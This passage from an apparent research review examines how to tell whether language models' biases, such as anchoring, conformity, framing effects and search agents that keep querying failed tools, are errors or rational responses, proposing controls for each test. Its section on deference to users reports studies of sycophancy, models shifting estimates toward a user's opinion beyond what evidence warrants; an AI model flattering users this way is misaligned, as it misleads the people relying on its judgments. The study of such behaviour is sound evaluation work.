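They also fit a much cruder rule, in which the model recalls the answer if it can and otherwise repeats the number in the question. Questions about quantities the model half knows, such as the populations of obscure towns, could separate the two explanations. If the model is responding rationally, the weight it puts on the anchor should rise gradually as the towns get more obscure. Bose's design allows for such questions, but he hasn't asked them. It would also help to tell the model that a random number generator produced the anchor. If its estimates of invented quantities still followed the anchor, that would be an error. In 3% to 4% of the invented questions, the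 model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher, which hints that it doesn't repeat every number it reads.

The same reasoning can also explain the absence of a sunk-cost effect. Bose states in the stories that continuing has poor prospects and that stopping is more cost-effective, so past spending gave no further information about which to choose. Across all twelve combinations of label, content and persona, mentioning past spending never changed the rate of continuing by more than 1.9 percentage points. But, as with Jev's investment stories, the right answer may have been too obvious for a weak effect to show.

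### Why naming the experiment matters

Conformity shows a different pattern. In Solomon Asch's experiment, a participant has to say which of three lines matches another in length, after several people secretly working with the experimenter have given the same wrong answer aloud. Participants go along with them about a third of the time. In Bose's version, five scripted participants write the wrong answer in a shared transcript before the model responds. gpt-oss-120B never followed them in 120 trials when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but followed them 83.3% of the time when the prompt named it as a conformity experiment.

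The name contains no information about the lines, so it can't have made the group's answer better evidence of their length. The model didn't misjudge the lines either, because in its conforming answers it gave the correct length and then went with the group. But the model can infer from the name how participants in this experiment are known to behave, and a model that reads that it is a participant may conclude that its task is to act like one. In that case it has understood the task differently from an experimenter who wants the right line, and its answer is poor evidence that it would give in to a wrong majority at work.

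The framing results look similar. In the textbook problem, 600 people face a deadly disease. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, while the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. A second wording describes the same programmes by how many people will die. People tend to choose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the certain option under both wordings. When the prompt named it, the model chose that option 99.4% of the time under the lives-saved wording and 37.5% under the deaths wording.

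This effect was larger with invented content, so the model can't just have been repeating the textbook result. It may have learned that framing experiments generally are supposed to produce a reversal, and answered accordingly. The sceptical persona reversed the effect, so the named model gambled more when the problem described gains. However, each version used only one scenario, so the difference between textbook and invented content could be due to those two scenarios.

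Mislabeling the line task in the prompt, for example as a study of anchoring, would help show whether the name affects the model's answers. If the model still followed the group, being in any psychology experiment may be enough to make it do so. If it stopped, the particular name would matter, perhaps only because the word "conformity" suggests what to do. Bose proposes this check but hasn't run it.

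PsyAgentBench is the work of one person, Bose, who ran everything except the conformity experiment only on gpt-oss-120B. The conformity result differs between models, because two Llama models almost never followed the group, even when the prompt named the experiment. The larger Llama model followed the group in 46.2% of trials after Bose added a persona that "values group harmony highly", which is close to an instruction to agree. With invented symbols instead of lines, the rate fell to 3.8%, as we would expect if the model had mostly been recalling Asch's study.

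### Copying other people's choices

Other people's choices can be good evidence. Someone who picks the busier of two unfamiliar restaurants is using what the other diners know. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy people's choices even when those choices carry no useful information. Both models date from 2024, so the results are more useful for designing such tests than for judging how current models behave.

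In the first study, the models read about two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. They also read that people nonetheless prefer, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. They then chose between a lottery, which paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability, and a guaranteed amount of one currency. In 37.5% of runs, the models took a guaranteed 10 Tenits over the lottery but not a guaranteed 10 Tanas. Yechiam and Tarabeih accept that this needn't be irrational, since people might prefer Tenits for some unknown reason. For example, more shops might take them.

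When the certain amount was only 5, the share fell to 17.0%, so the models copied people less when it would cost them more. But even 17.0% is hard to justify, because at the stated exchange rate both of the lottery's prizes are worth twice as much as 5 Tenits. Even a very cautious chooser should take the lottery unless they think a Tana is worth less than half a Tenit, and the prompt gives no reason to believe that.

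The second study reversed the amounts, so that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone who values the two currencies equally would choose the larger amount, so Yechiam and Tarabeih regard this choice as uninformative. The models still favoured the chosen currency about as strongly as before. In its written answers, GPT-4o always interpreted the choices as a preference for that currency.

The prompt gave the models more information than this account suggests. It still stated that people treat the currencies differently, and the closest of the four reported choices, 413 Tenits over 407 Tanas, implies that people value a Tana at no more than about 1.015 Tenits. If people do favour one currency, it is probably Tenits, since any preference for Tanas could be at most about 1.5%. GPT-4o's inference was therefore reasonable, but it doesn't justify giving up half the money. A cleaner test would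 omit the statement that people treat the currencies differently and include some choices of the larger amount in each currency.

In the third study, the models read about an invented experiment in which people accepted or rejected bets on a fair coin. A win always paid $6, and the possible loss ranged from $2 to $7. In one condition the people were loss averse, giving losses more weight than equal gains, and in the other they were gain seeking. The models then decided whether they would accept the same bets. Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated the weight each model gave to losses relative to gains, where 1 means equal weight.

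| Model | After reading about loss-averse people (10,583 / 43) | After reading about gain-seeking people (10,583 / 43) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 / 1.22 | 1.07 / 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.74 / 1.74 | 0.94 / 0.93 |

The models copied a group of 43 people about as much as a group of 10,583, which Yechiam and Tarabeih take as a sign of shallow copying. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that chose whatever most people would probably choose would also make the same choice after reading about either group. If 60% of 43 people reject a bet, the true figure for people in general could easily be 15 points higher or lower, but there is still roughly a 90% chance that most people would reject it, assuming a majority either way was equally likely beforehand. To test whether a model gives small samples less weight, the experimenter could describe a large group that mostly accepted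 a bet and a small one that mostly rejected it.

A stronger objection is that the models didn't need other people's choices. The prompt gave every payoff and probability, so a model trying to win as much money as possible should have given those choices no weight, just as it should ignore an anchor when the answer is already known. But the question asked only what the models would do and didn't state a goal, so they may have had another aim. A model with no settled attitude to losses might reasonably treat the other people's choices as a guide to the kind of answer wanted.

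One follow-up suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. When GPT-4o answered all the bets together instead of one at a time, the description of other people changed its choices only for the bet with equal gains and losses, where copying them costs nothing on average. The model could therefore follow a better policy without more information, so the copying that lowered its expected winnings in the original format looks like an error if the goal is to win money.

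In the fourth study, the models read the abstract of one of three real meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) of loss aversion in people, and then answered similar questions. With no abstract, GPT-4o gave losses 1.09 times the weight of gains. This rose to 1.79 after the abstract that reported the strongest loss aversion, and was 1.04 after the one that reported the weakest. The full papers had a similar effect. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because papers that describe loss aversion as a bias made the model more biased.

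But the prompt also told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided below". The information was a report of how people weigh losses, so answering as those people would is a natural way to comply. As with the named conformity experiment, the instruction may have changed the task. The study would be more convincing if the models had read the abstracts as background and been explicitly told to win as much money as possible.

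### When the wording is evidence

Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that framing effects, in which people react differently to logically equivalent descriptions, can be reasonable. If speakers tend to choose different words in different circumstances, a listener can learn something from the choice. Reacting differently to "80% of patients survive" and "20% of patients die" is therefore not necessarily an error, even though each statement implies the other.

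One experiment used dice with one black side and five white ones, or the reverse. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. When each colour had come up three times, 83% described the result by the number of black rolls if the die had one black side, but only 36% did if it had five. People apparently mention what is more frequent than they expected.

Suppose that a listener knows the result and thinks both kinds of die equally likely. If the speaker mentions black, the probability that black is the rare colour becomes

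$$\frac{0.83}{0.83+0.36} \approx 0.70$$

and if the speaker mentions white, it becomes 0.17/(0.17 + 0.64), or about 0.21. The two descriptions of the result are logically equivalent, but they aren't what Sher and McKenzie call information equivalent.

Listeners use this kind of information. In another experiment, participants had a full glass of water and an empty one. They were more likely to hand over the one that had started out full when the experimenter asked for "a half-empty cup" than when the experimenter asked for "a half-full cup". McKenzie and Nelson had found similar results in 2003 with written questions about cups and medical treatments. If a doctor describes a treatment by its death rate, a patient who doesn't know the usual rate has some reason to suspect that this one is high. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar explanation for why people prefer ground beef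 that is "75% lean" to beef that is "25% fat".

*The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) showed that these inferences can produce a framing effect on their own. Some participants read that a basketball player had made 40% of his shots, others that he had missed 60%, and both groups estimated how well a typical player does. On average, the first group estimated that a typical player makes 42% of his shots, and the second group estimated 49%. The experimenters passed each estimate to a new participant, who read about the player's hits and misses together. Although all the new participants read the same description, those given an estimate from the first group rated the player 5.50 out of 10 on average, and those given one from the second group rated him 4.46.

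Their second experiment was close to the test PsyAgentBench applied to anchoring. People who knew nothing about professional basketball rated a player 2.27 points higher when they read about the free throws he had made instead of those he had missed. For the most knowledgeable people, the estimated gap was only 0.56 points. Basketball knowledge made almost no difference to a framing effect on a medical question, so the knowledgeable people weren't simply harder to sway in general. But men showed no framing effect at any level of knowledge, so the evidence comes from the women in the sample.

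This argument is strongest for descriptions of a single percentage. Sher and McKenzie write that they don't know whether it explains the disease problem, where people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. They do have some preliminary evidence that the wording can be a clue to which option the speaker prefers. Among people who preferred the certain option, 81% described it by the number of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble.

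Language models are trained on text by people who choose their words this way, so they could have learned to draw the same inferences. An experimenter who picks the wording at random breaks the link between the words and the facts, but the model isn't told this, so its response may be sensible in ordinary conversation. The wording could also lead a model to defer to the user's apparent belief, which is a separate issue from whether the wording is good evidence.

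Researchers could test a language model in two parts, as Leong and colleagues did with people. First, they would show the model one description of a treatment and ask it to estimate the usual survival rate. Then they would give that estimate to a fresh run of the model, along with the treatment's survival and death rates. If the second run reproduced the framing effect, the model's inferences would be enough to explain it. Researchers could also state the usual rate from the start, or tell the model that a coin toss decided the wording. A rational response to the wording should then shrink or disappear.

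### What a framing test has to control

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four problems like the disease problem, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. The models answered without reasoning first, and the prompts didn't name the experiment. All six chose the certain option less often when the problem described the outcomes as losses rather than gains, by between 27 and 79 percentage points. gpt-oss-120B didn't show this shift when the prompt didn't name the experiment, perhaps because it reasons before it answers. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which the wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models.

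They also let the models read up to four of seven cards with further facts about the options. If the wording matters because the model lacks information, it should matter less as the model reads more. GPT-4.1's results fit this prediction, with its gap falling from 62 points with no cards to 4 points with four. But most of the added facts counted against the gamble, so they could have pushed the model toward the certain option without making it less sensitive to the wording. Cards that favoured neither option would avoid this problem.

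GPT-4o-mini's choices are harder to defend as rational. When problems described losses, it took the certain option 60% of the time with two cards and only 34% of the time with four, even though the extra facts mostly gave it more reason to take that option. Its gap with four cards was 66 points, slightly more than with none. One possible reason is that in nearly every run it opened the worst-case card, which restates the outcomes as losses, but that wouldn't make the choice a good use of the information.

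The two wordings also have to convey the same facts. "200 people are saved for certain" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, while "400 people will die for certain" states it. Chandramouli and Gernand found that the outbreak problem caused nearly all of the remaining gap in two models. With cards available, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o chose the certain option in 73% and 66% of runs when the outbreak problem mentioned deaths, and in at least 96.7% of runs in every other scenario. Either the mention of deaths or the resemblance to a famous problem could be responsible. A version that gives both numbers would be a neutral comparison.

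Each topic should appear in both the gain and the loss wording. Otherwise, an apparent difference between gains and losses could come from a difference in topic, such as outbreaks versus wildfires. Each problem also needs several paraphrases, because with no cards, rewording the problems while keeping the numbers and the frame changed the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

A model can respond very differently to logically equivalent prompts without making an error. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflict. The models chose one option 4.3% of the time when the description emphasised the risk to the individual, and 68.8% of the time when it emphasised cooperation. A model could reasonably treat the emphasis as a sign of what the user cares about, unless the prompt states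 the goal.

### Puzzles that models already know

A model may also do well on a bias test because the answer was in its training data. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested models from eight developers, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, with and without reasoning. The models got 96% of standard probability exercises right on average, but only 59% of a set of counterintuitive ones. They were nearly perfect on famous paradoxes in their usual form, but average performance fell by more than 20% when similar problems were set in unfamiliar stories.

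One of the disguised problems reverses the answer to the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, one of three doors hides a car and the others hide goats. You choose a door, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and you should switch because the car is behind the remaining door with probability 2/3. In the new version, sheep replace the goats. One sheep, which only you can recognise, is worth a fortune, and you want to win it. After you choose, the host picks at random from the other doors that hide a sheep, and reveals the ordinary one.

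If you chose the valuable sheep, the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If you chose the car, the host could have revealed either sheep, so there was only a 1/2 chance of seeing the ordinary one. The probability that your door hides the valuable sheep is therefore

$$\frac{\tfrac13 \times 1}{\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12} = \frac23$$

and you should keep your door. Several models recommended switching.

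A problem's resemblance to a famous puzzle is a cue, and a model that can't solve the problem may do well to give the puzzle's answer, just as it may do well to use an anchor when it has no other information. But this problem takes only one application of Bayes' rule, and the models could write up to 40,000 tokens. Recommending a switch was an error for a model that could have done the calculation.

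The drop on disguised problems is only an approximate measure of recall. Avena and colleagues report that stronger models sometimes recognised the original puzzle despite the new story, which would make the drop underestimate recall. An unfamiliar story may also be harder to follow, and that would inflate the drop.

Recognition can make a model look better or worse than it is. It helped these models answer classic paradoxes correctly, and it may have led gpt-oss-120B to imitate human mistakes once the prompt named the experiment. A matched control can separate recall from reasoning without making one version harder to read. For example, an experimenter could keep the story about the sheep and change only the prize you want. You should switch if you want the car and stay if you want the valuable sheep. A model that relies on its memory of the original puzzle will recommend switching both times.

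## Comparing choices with the model's own stated probabilities

In most decisions a model lacks some of the facts, and it would be unfair to judge it by facts it couldn't know. An evaluator can ask the model for its probabilities and check whether its later estimates and choices fit them. This test allows for ignorance because it measures only how well the model used its beliefs, even if they were false. Here, a belief just means an elicited probability, which is one the model states when asked.

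Suppose the search agent in the earlier example states that its tool finds an existing answer 10% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. It then stops after fourteen failed searches instead of nine. The five extra searches come from its poor estimate, and stopping after fourteen was the right choice given that estimate.

### How far an opinion should move an estimate

Let *H* be a claim and *E* a piece of evidence. The probability that both are true equals *P*(*E* | *H*) × *P*(*H*), and also *P*(*H* | *E*) × *P*(*E*). Setting these equal, and counting both ways in which *E* can arise, gives Bayes' rule:

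$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \neg H)\,(1 - P(H))}$$

Suppose a user asks whether a supplier will deliver on time, and adds that they think it will. Without the opinion, the model puts the chance at 0.6. It also estimates that the user would express this opinion with probability 0.5 if the supplier will deliver on time, and 0.25 if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate should be 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. If the model reports 0.9, its estimate is 0.15 too high.

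The excess is easier to interpret in odds. The model's stated probabilities imply that the user is twice as likely to express this opinion if the claim is true as if it is false, so the opinion should double the odds from 1.5 to 3, which is a probability of 0.75. The model reported 0.9, or odds of 9, as if the opinion multiplied the odds by six. Half of the rise from 0.6 to 0.9 was justified, so a test that counted any movement toward the user as flattery would have reported an error twice as large as the real one.

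The benchmark depends on the probabilities the model states. If the model had said 0.1 instead of 0.25, the right answer would have been 0.88, and 0.9 would have looked fine. A model could therefore pass by understating how often users are wrong. Its stated probabilities may also contradict each other. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that the models of the time often broke the rules of probability and gave varying answers to the same question. One check is to ask the model how likely the user was to express the opinion at all, which in this example should be 0.4.

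### Deference to users

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) used Bayes' rule to study sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Models estimated how an unfinished conversation would end, whether an action was moral, or whether it was socially acceptable, and were then given another fact. For example, a model might assess a woman's decision to skip a friend's wedding because it was too far away, then be told that she supports three children and can't take more days off.

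The fact came in three forms. The neutral form told the model to "suppose we know" that the fact was true. In the other two, either a named stranger or the user ("I") believed in the outcome because of the fact. Atwell and colleagues argue that a model that treats an opinion purely as evidence should react about equally to the stranger and the user. They measured each shift as a change in log odds.

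| Model | Shift from neutral to stranger | Further shift from stranger to user | Where the further shift would take a 50% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

Every model moved further toward the user's opinion than toward the stranger's, but in the last two models the difference was small. About four-fifths of GPT-4o mini's shift also appeared when the opinion came from a stranger, so a test without that control would have greatly overstated its deference to users.

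A user may know more about the situation than a stranger does, so giving the user's opinion some extra weight could be reasonable. To find out how much, the experimenters would have needed to ask each model how likely the user was to hold the opinion if it was true and if it was false. They asked for these probabilities only for the added fact, so their Bayesian benchmark gives the opinion no weight, whoever holds it.

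By that benchmark, the models were inconsistent before they read any opinion. The typical gap between a model's estimate and the one implied by its other answers (the root mean square error) ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. Adding the user's opinion changed this gap by less than 0.06 in every model, so most of the inconsistency did not come from pleasing the user. Some of it may come from the wording of the question. Asking GPT-4o mini how many times out of ten it would predict the outcome, instead of asking for a percentage, raised its gap from 0.20 to 0.42.

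Atwell and colleagues also report that sycophancy increased the error when a model had already moved too far, and usually reduced it when a model hadn't moved far enough. The first result is true by arithmetic, because an estimate that is already too high gets further from the benchmark if it rises. The second means that sycophancy can hide weak updating by reducing the error.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers. The extra shift toward the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift toward the stranger rose from −0.04 to 0.66. The model treated the user and the stranger more equally, partly because it had started to follow the stranger.

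### Revisions that a prior should not predict

Bayes' rule also limits how a belief can change on average. In the supplier example, the model expects the user to express the opinion with probability 0.4, which would raise its estimate to 0.75. If the user doesn't express it, the same rule gives 0.5. The average is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, exactly where the model started. This is the martingale property:

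$$\mathbb{E}[\,b_{\text{later}} \mid b_{\text{now}}\,] = b_{\text{now}}$$

A reasoner who expects to become more confident after thinking further should already be more confident. So the reasoner's current belief should not predict the direction of later revisions.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test that doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. They fit a straight line to many pairs of starting beliefs and revisions:

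$$b_{\text{later}} - b_{\text{now}} = \beta_0 + M\,b_{\text{now}} + \varepsilon$$

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. If it is positive, high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, for example, the average revision is 0.08 higher for beliefs that start at 0.9 than for beliefs that start at 0.1.

The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online debating forum and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. The models reasoned step by step under three system prompts. Of the 54 scores, 51 were positive. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. Each figure covers only one step of reasoning. When two copies of a model debated a forecast instead, none of the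 18 scores differed significantly from zero. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall.

These beliefs are GPT-4o's ratings of the confidence expressed in the models' reasoning, rather than numbers the models stated themselves. Random mistakes in the ratings can't easily explain the positive scores, because if GPT-4o rated an opening too high by chance, its later ratings would tend to be lower. A more serious possibility is that models begin with cautious wording and express their full confidence only at the end. This would produce a positive score even if their beliefs never changed.

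The score also penalizes ignorance more than the comparison with Bayes' rule does. The martingale property holds for the model's own expectations, whereas the regression uses what actually happens. Suppose a model starts with a 0.7 probability of yes on questions where the answer is yes 90% of the time, and 0.3 on questions where it is yes 10% of the time. Conclusive evidence would raise its probability by 0.2 on average in the first group and lower it by 0.2 in the second. The score would be 1 even though every revision followed Bayes' rule, because the starting beliefs were too cautious.

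The set-ups with scores further from zero produced less accurate forecasts. This suggests that caution isn't the whole explanation, because if the models had merely started too cautiously, becoming more confident should have improved their forecasts. On the line He and colleagues fitted, forecasts at a score of zero were slightly better than always answering 50%, and forecasts at a score of 0.04 were worse than that. This is a correlation across models and prompts, and they say they did not demonstrate it for paper decisions.

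### A poor prior or poor updating

A model may give the wrong probability because its initial estimate was wrong or because it handled the evidence badly. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, separated these causes using a task simple enough that the correct probabilities can be calculated exactly. They gave open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences about a coin flip and measured the probabilities the models assigned to "heads" and "tails" as the next word. These output probabilities can differ from those a model would state if asked.

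All the models started with a bias toward heads. Versions without instruction training gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated how often the coin landed on heads. A few example flips improved the predictions much more than the stated rate did, but even after 100 flips the predictions didn't fully match the right distribution.

A poor prior can look like poor updating. Suppose one model starts as if it had already seen seven heads and three tails, and another as if it had seen five of each. Both then see three heads and seven tails. The first should now give heads a probability of 10/20, or 50%, and the second 8/20, or 40%. If they do, both have updated correctly, and their answers differ only because their priors differ. Gupta and colleagues concluded that most of the errors they found came from the prior.

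They also tried a coin that changed. It landed on heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. Someone who weighted all the flips equally would end near 50%, but the models moved further toward the new rate. A modified Bayesian rule described them better, in which the running counts of heads (*a*) and tails (*b*) shrink by a factor γ before each new flip:

$$a \leftarrow \gamma a + [\text{heads}], \qquad b \leftarrow \gamma b + [\text{tails}], \qquad P(\text{heads}) = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

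The bracket is 1 if the flip had that result and 0 otherwise. When γ is 1, old flips count as much as new ones. With γ at 0.9, the first 50 flips would have almost no influence by the end. Discounting old flips is sensible if the coin's bias may have changed, but it is an error if the bias is fixed, so the norm has to specify which is the case.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) used the martingale property to examine how models learn from examples in a prompt. He et al. describe the results as evidence that this learning isn't Bayesian. Gupta and colleagues note that the paper also considered exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the examples doesn't matter. A model that discounts old flips violates this assumption, because its estimate changes when the same flips come in a different order. It can therefore follow a modified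 Bayesian rule closely while failing a test of the standard one, which helps reconcile the two findings.

### Judging a source useless and searching again

A model may have sensible beliefs and then fail to act on them. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) tested for this in seven search agents. Each question required two facts from a collection of ten paragraphs, and the agent could take eight actions, including its answer. The experimenters made the search tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs about unrelated questions. On some questions the tool failed throughout, while on others it recovered after one to three failures or began to fail later.

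After each result, the experimenters copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the last result was useful or useless. The original conversation didn't include this exchange, so it couldn't affect the agent's next action. The agents whose answers they recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five useless verdicts in a row, five of the seven agents answered the original question at most 7% of the time. Otherwise, these five kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions, and when the experimenters forced it to answer there, it was right on 114 of them.

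In dead-end histories, Xiao and Yu measured whether agents changed direction at all. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know what made them stop. Simply checking whether agents stop more often after longer runs of useless results would be misleading, because a long run also takes time. An agent that always answers at its sixth action would seem to be responding to the evidence. They therefore compared histories at the same step:

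$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{every result judged useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful})$$

This time-matched contrast is zero for an agent that decides when to stop based only on elapsed time, and positive for one that stops because useless results have accumulated. The table shows the contrast for the four open-weight models tested most fully.

| Model | No help | Budget stated | Stopping rule stated | Running count shown | Stopping rule enforced |
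|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.31 | −0.24 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.15 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.08 | not run | +0.33 |

A negative value can be rational, since an agent that found something useful earlier has a good reason to answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each additional useless verdict separately from the effect of earlier useful results. In the three smaller models without help, another useless verdict lowered the probability of answering by 0.01 or 0.02.

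The stopping rule was to answer after five useless results in a row. Putting it in the prompt had little effect. In the enforced version, the program running the agent removed the search actions after the fifth "useless" verdict, so the contrast in the last column is positive by design. Enforcing the rule also raised the success rate, averaged over all the patterns of failure, from 50.1% to 59.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.6 to 6.4 points for the open-weight models. The threshold suited tools that recovered after at most three failures, and would need changing for tools that take longer.

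Agents may keep searching because their only alternative is to give up. To test this, the experimenters added a backup tool that searched an intact copy of the paragraphs. The prompt described it as slower and costlier, and suggested using it if the main tool didn't help. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B usually switched at the first useless result, which was reasonable. But by the fourth action, Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 49%. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate was 5%, compared with 50% when the main tool worked. None of the four models became noticeably more likely to switch as useless results accumulated.

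Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help, but it still ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have made it answer. Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length made it stop early regardless of the evidence. When the tool would have recovered after two failures, Qwen3-32B answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result.

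### Why missing information is not an excuse

Calling a result useless doesn't commit an agent to stopping, because the next search may still work. Zhang and colleagues therefore also asked three of the models for two probabilities, the chance of answering correctly if they answered now and the chance if they continued. Call these *a* and *b*. If each search costs *c* and the agent expects to make *n* more, it should continue only when

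$$b - a > nc$$

The agent's uncertainty about the tool is already included in *b*, its stated probability of success if it searches again. If it assigns some chance to the tool recovering, *b* should be higher. Suppose an agent states *a* = 0.20 for success without another search and *b* = 0.15, then searches again. Missing information can't justify that choice, because by the agent's own estimates another search makes success less likely, even if searching uses no resources.

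Llama-3.1-8B's stated probabilities favoured answering at 595 decision points, but it answered at only 32 of them. Qwen2.5-7B answered at 267 of the 2,443 points where its stated probabilities favoured answering. These are the clearest mismatches in the study. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, overestimated its chances of success if it kept searching a failing source, so some of its persistence may have been a reasonable response to a false belief. Better information about the tool might help it.

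This comparison doesn't rule out other justifications for the agents' behavior. The basic prompt didn't mention the limit of eight actions or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong, and the agents may have interpreted the prompt as forbidding answers without evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested these possibilities too. Permission to answer from memory hardly changed the behavior of Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, and made Qwen3-8B answer too early. When the prompt stated the limit, the three smaller models mostly waited until the last action to answer. Waiting is defensible if searches carry no penalty, but the models still waited when each search deducted 0.05 points and a correct answer earned 1. After five useless results, two more searches would lose 0.10 points, so they would be worthwhile only if they raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

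A similar gap appears outside search. Pal and colleagues (2025) compared models' stated confidence with their bets. According to *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), they found that well-calibrated confidence did not necessarily lead to consistent actions.

Tools can also distort a model's confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), access to web search made agents more overconfident, while access to a code interpreter made them less so. An overconfident agent that stops searching too early may be acting rationally given its beliefs. In that case, its choices would match its stated probabilities, and the developer would need to correct its confidence rather than how it acts on that confidence.

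### Whether the stated probability is the one that guides the choice

The main objection to all these tests is that a model could use one process to state a probability when asked and another to choose its actions. A mismatch would then show only that the two outputs differ, not that the model failed to act on what it believed.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, propose two checks. The first tests whether the stated probability includes everything the model knows that matters to the choice. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of having a disease and recommends treatment for 100 of them. If 45 of those 100 have the disease and 15 of the other 100 do, the 30% was right on average, but the model's choices reflected information that its stated probability left out. The second tests whether choices change with the stated probability.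 As the probability rises, the model should move toward actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill.

Neither check requires knowing how much the model values each outcome. But Yamin and colleagues must assume that those values depend only on the action and the patient's true condition. If they could also depend on everything the model had read about the patient, some set of values would justify any pattern of choices, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. Passing one check isn't enough, because a model that states random numbers and acts at random passes the first.

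In diagnosis tasks from four areas of medicine, the models' choices revealed information that their stated probabilities left out, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that stated probabilities measured beliefs relatively well, especially in highly capable models. The objection is therefore most serious for small models, including the three for which Zhang and colleagues compared stated probabilities with actions.

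Some of their other results answer part of it. The open-weight models' own written reasoning agreed with the "useless" verdicts at 87% to 96% of decision points, so those verdicts weren't just a product of the separate question. On the source that failed throughout, continuing led to a correct answer at most 4% of the time, so the models weren't acting on accurate knowledge that they had failed to state. When the experimenters wrote each verdict and the running count into the context, the count still didn't make the smaller models stop. The judgment being unavailable when they chose therefore doesn't fully explain their choices.

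The persistence could still come from a false, unstated expectation that the next search would work, or from a preference for searching regardless of the chance of success. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* cites a second 2026 paper by Yamin and colleagues, in which models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the ones a user specified. A model that does this might ignore a stated price of 0.05 per search even when its probabilities are accurate.

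An experimenter could narrow this down by telling the agent the probability that the tool will recover, 2% in one condition and 60% in the other, while keeping the same useless results in both. If the agent's stated probability follows these figures but its choices don't, lack of information is unlikely to be the cause. If neither changes between conditions, the agent may have disbelieved or ignored the figures, and its later choices would be weak evidence about how well it acts on its beliefs.

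## Changing the cost of information and computation

If a shortage of information or computation causes a behaviour, relieving the shortage should change it. Reading one more document makes sense only if the gain in accuracy is worth more than the cost. Suppose a document would raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.80 to 0.85 at a cost of 0.10 points. An agent that gets 1 point for a correct answer should skip it, because the extra accuracy is worth only 0.05 points. The same agent should read it if a correct answer is worth 10 points, or if reading is free. Lowering the cost or raising the stakes can therefore test whether costs explain a hasty answer. If the limit is a fixed number of tool calls, raising the stakes won't give the agent more calls, but raising the limit should still change the behaviour.

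An agent that answers just as hastily when reading carries no penalty and the stakes are high must be hasty for some reason other than that penalty. If the agent changes its answer when given more information, that is weaker evidence that the original answer was a rational response to constraints, because extra information can also correct mistakes. For example, an agent might trust the first document it sees for no good reason, and drop the wrong answer only when someone shows it four more.

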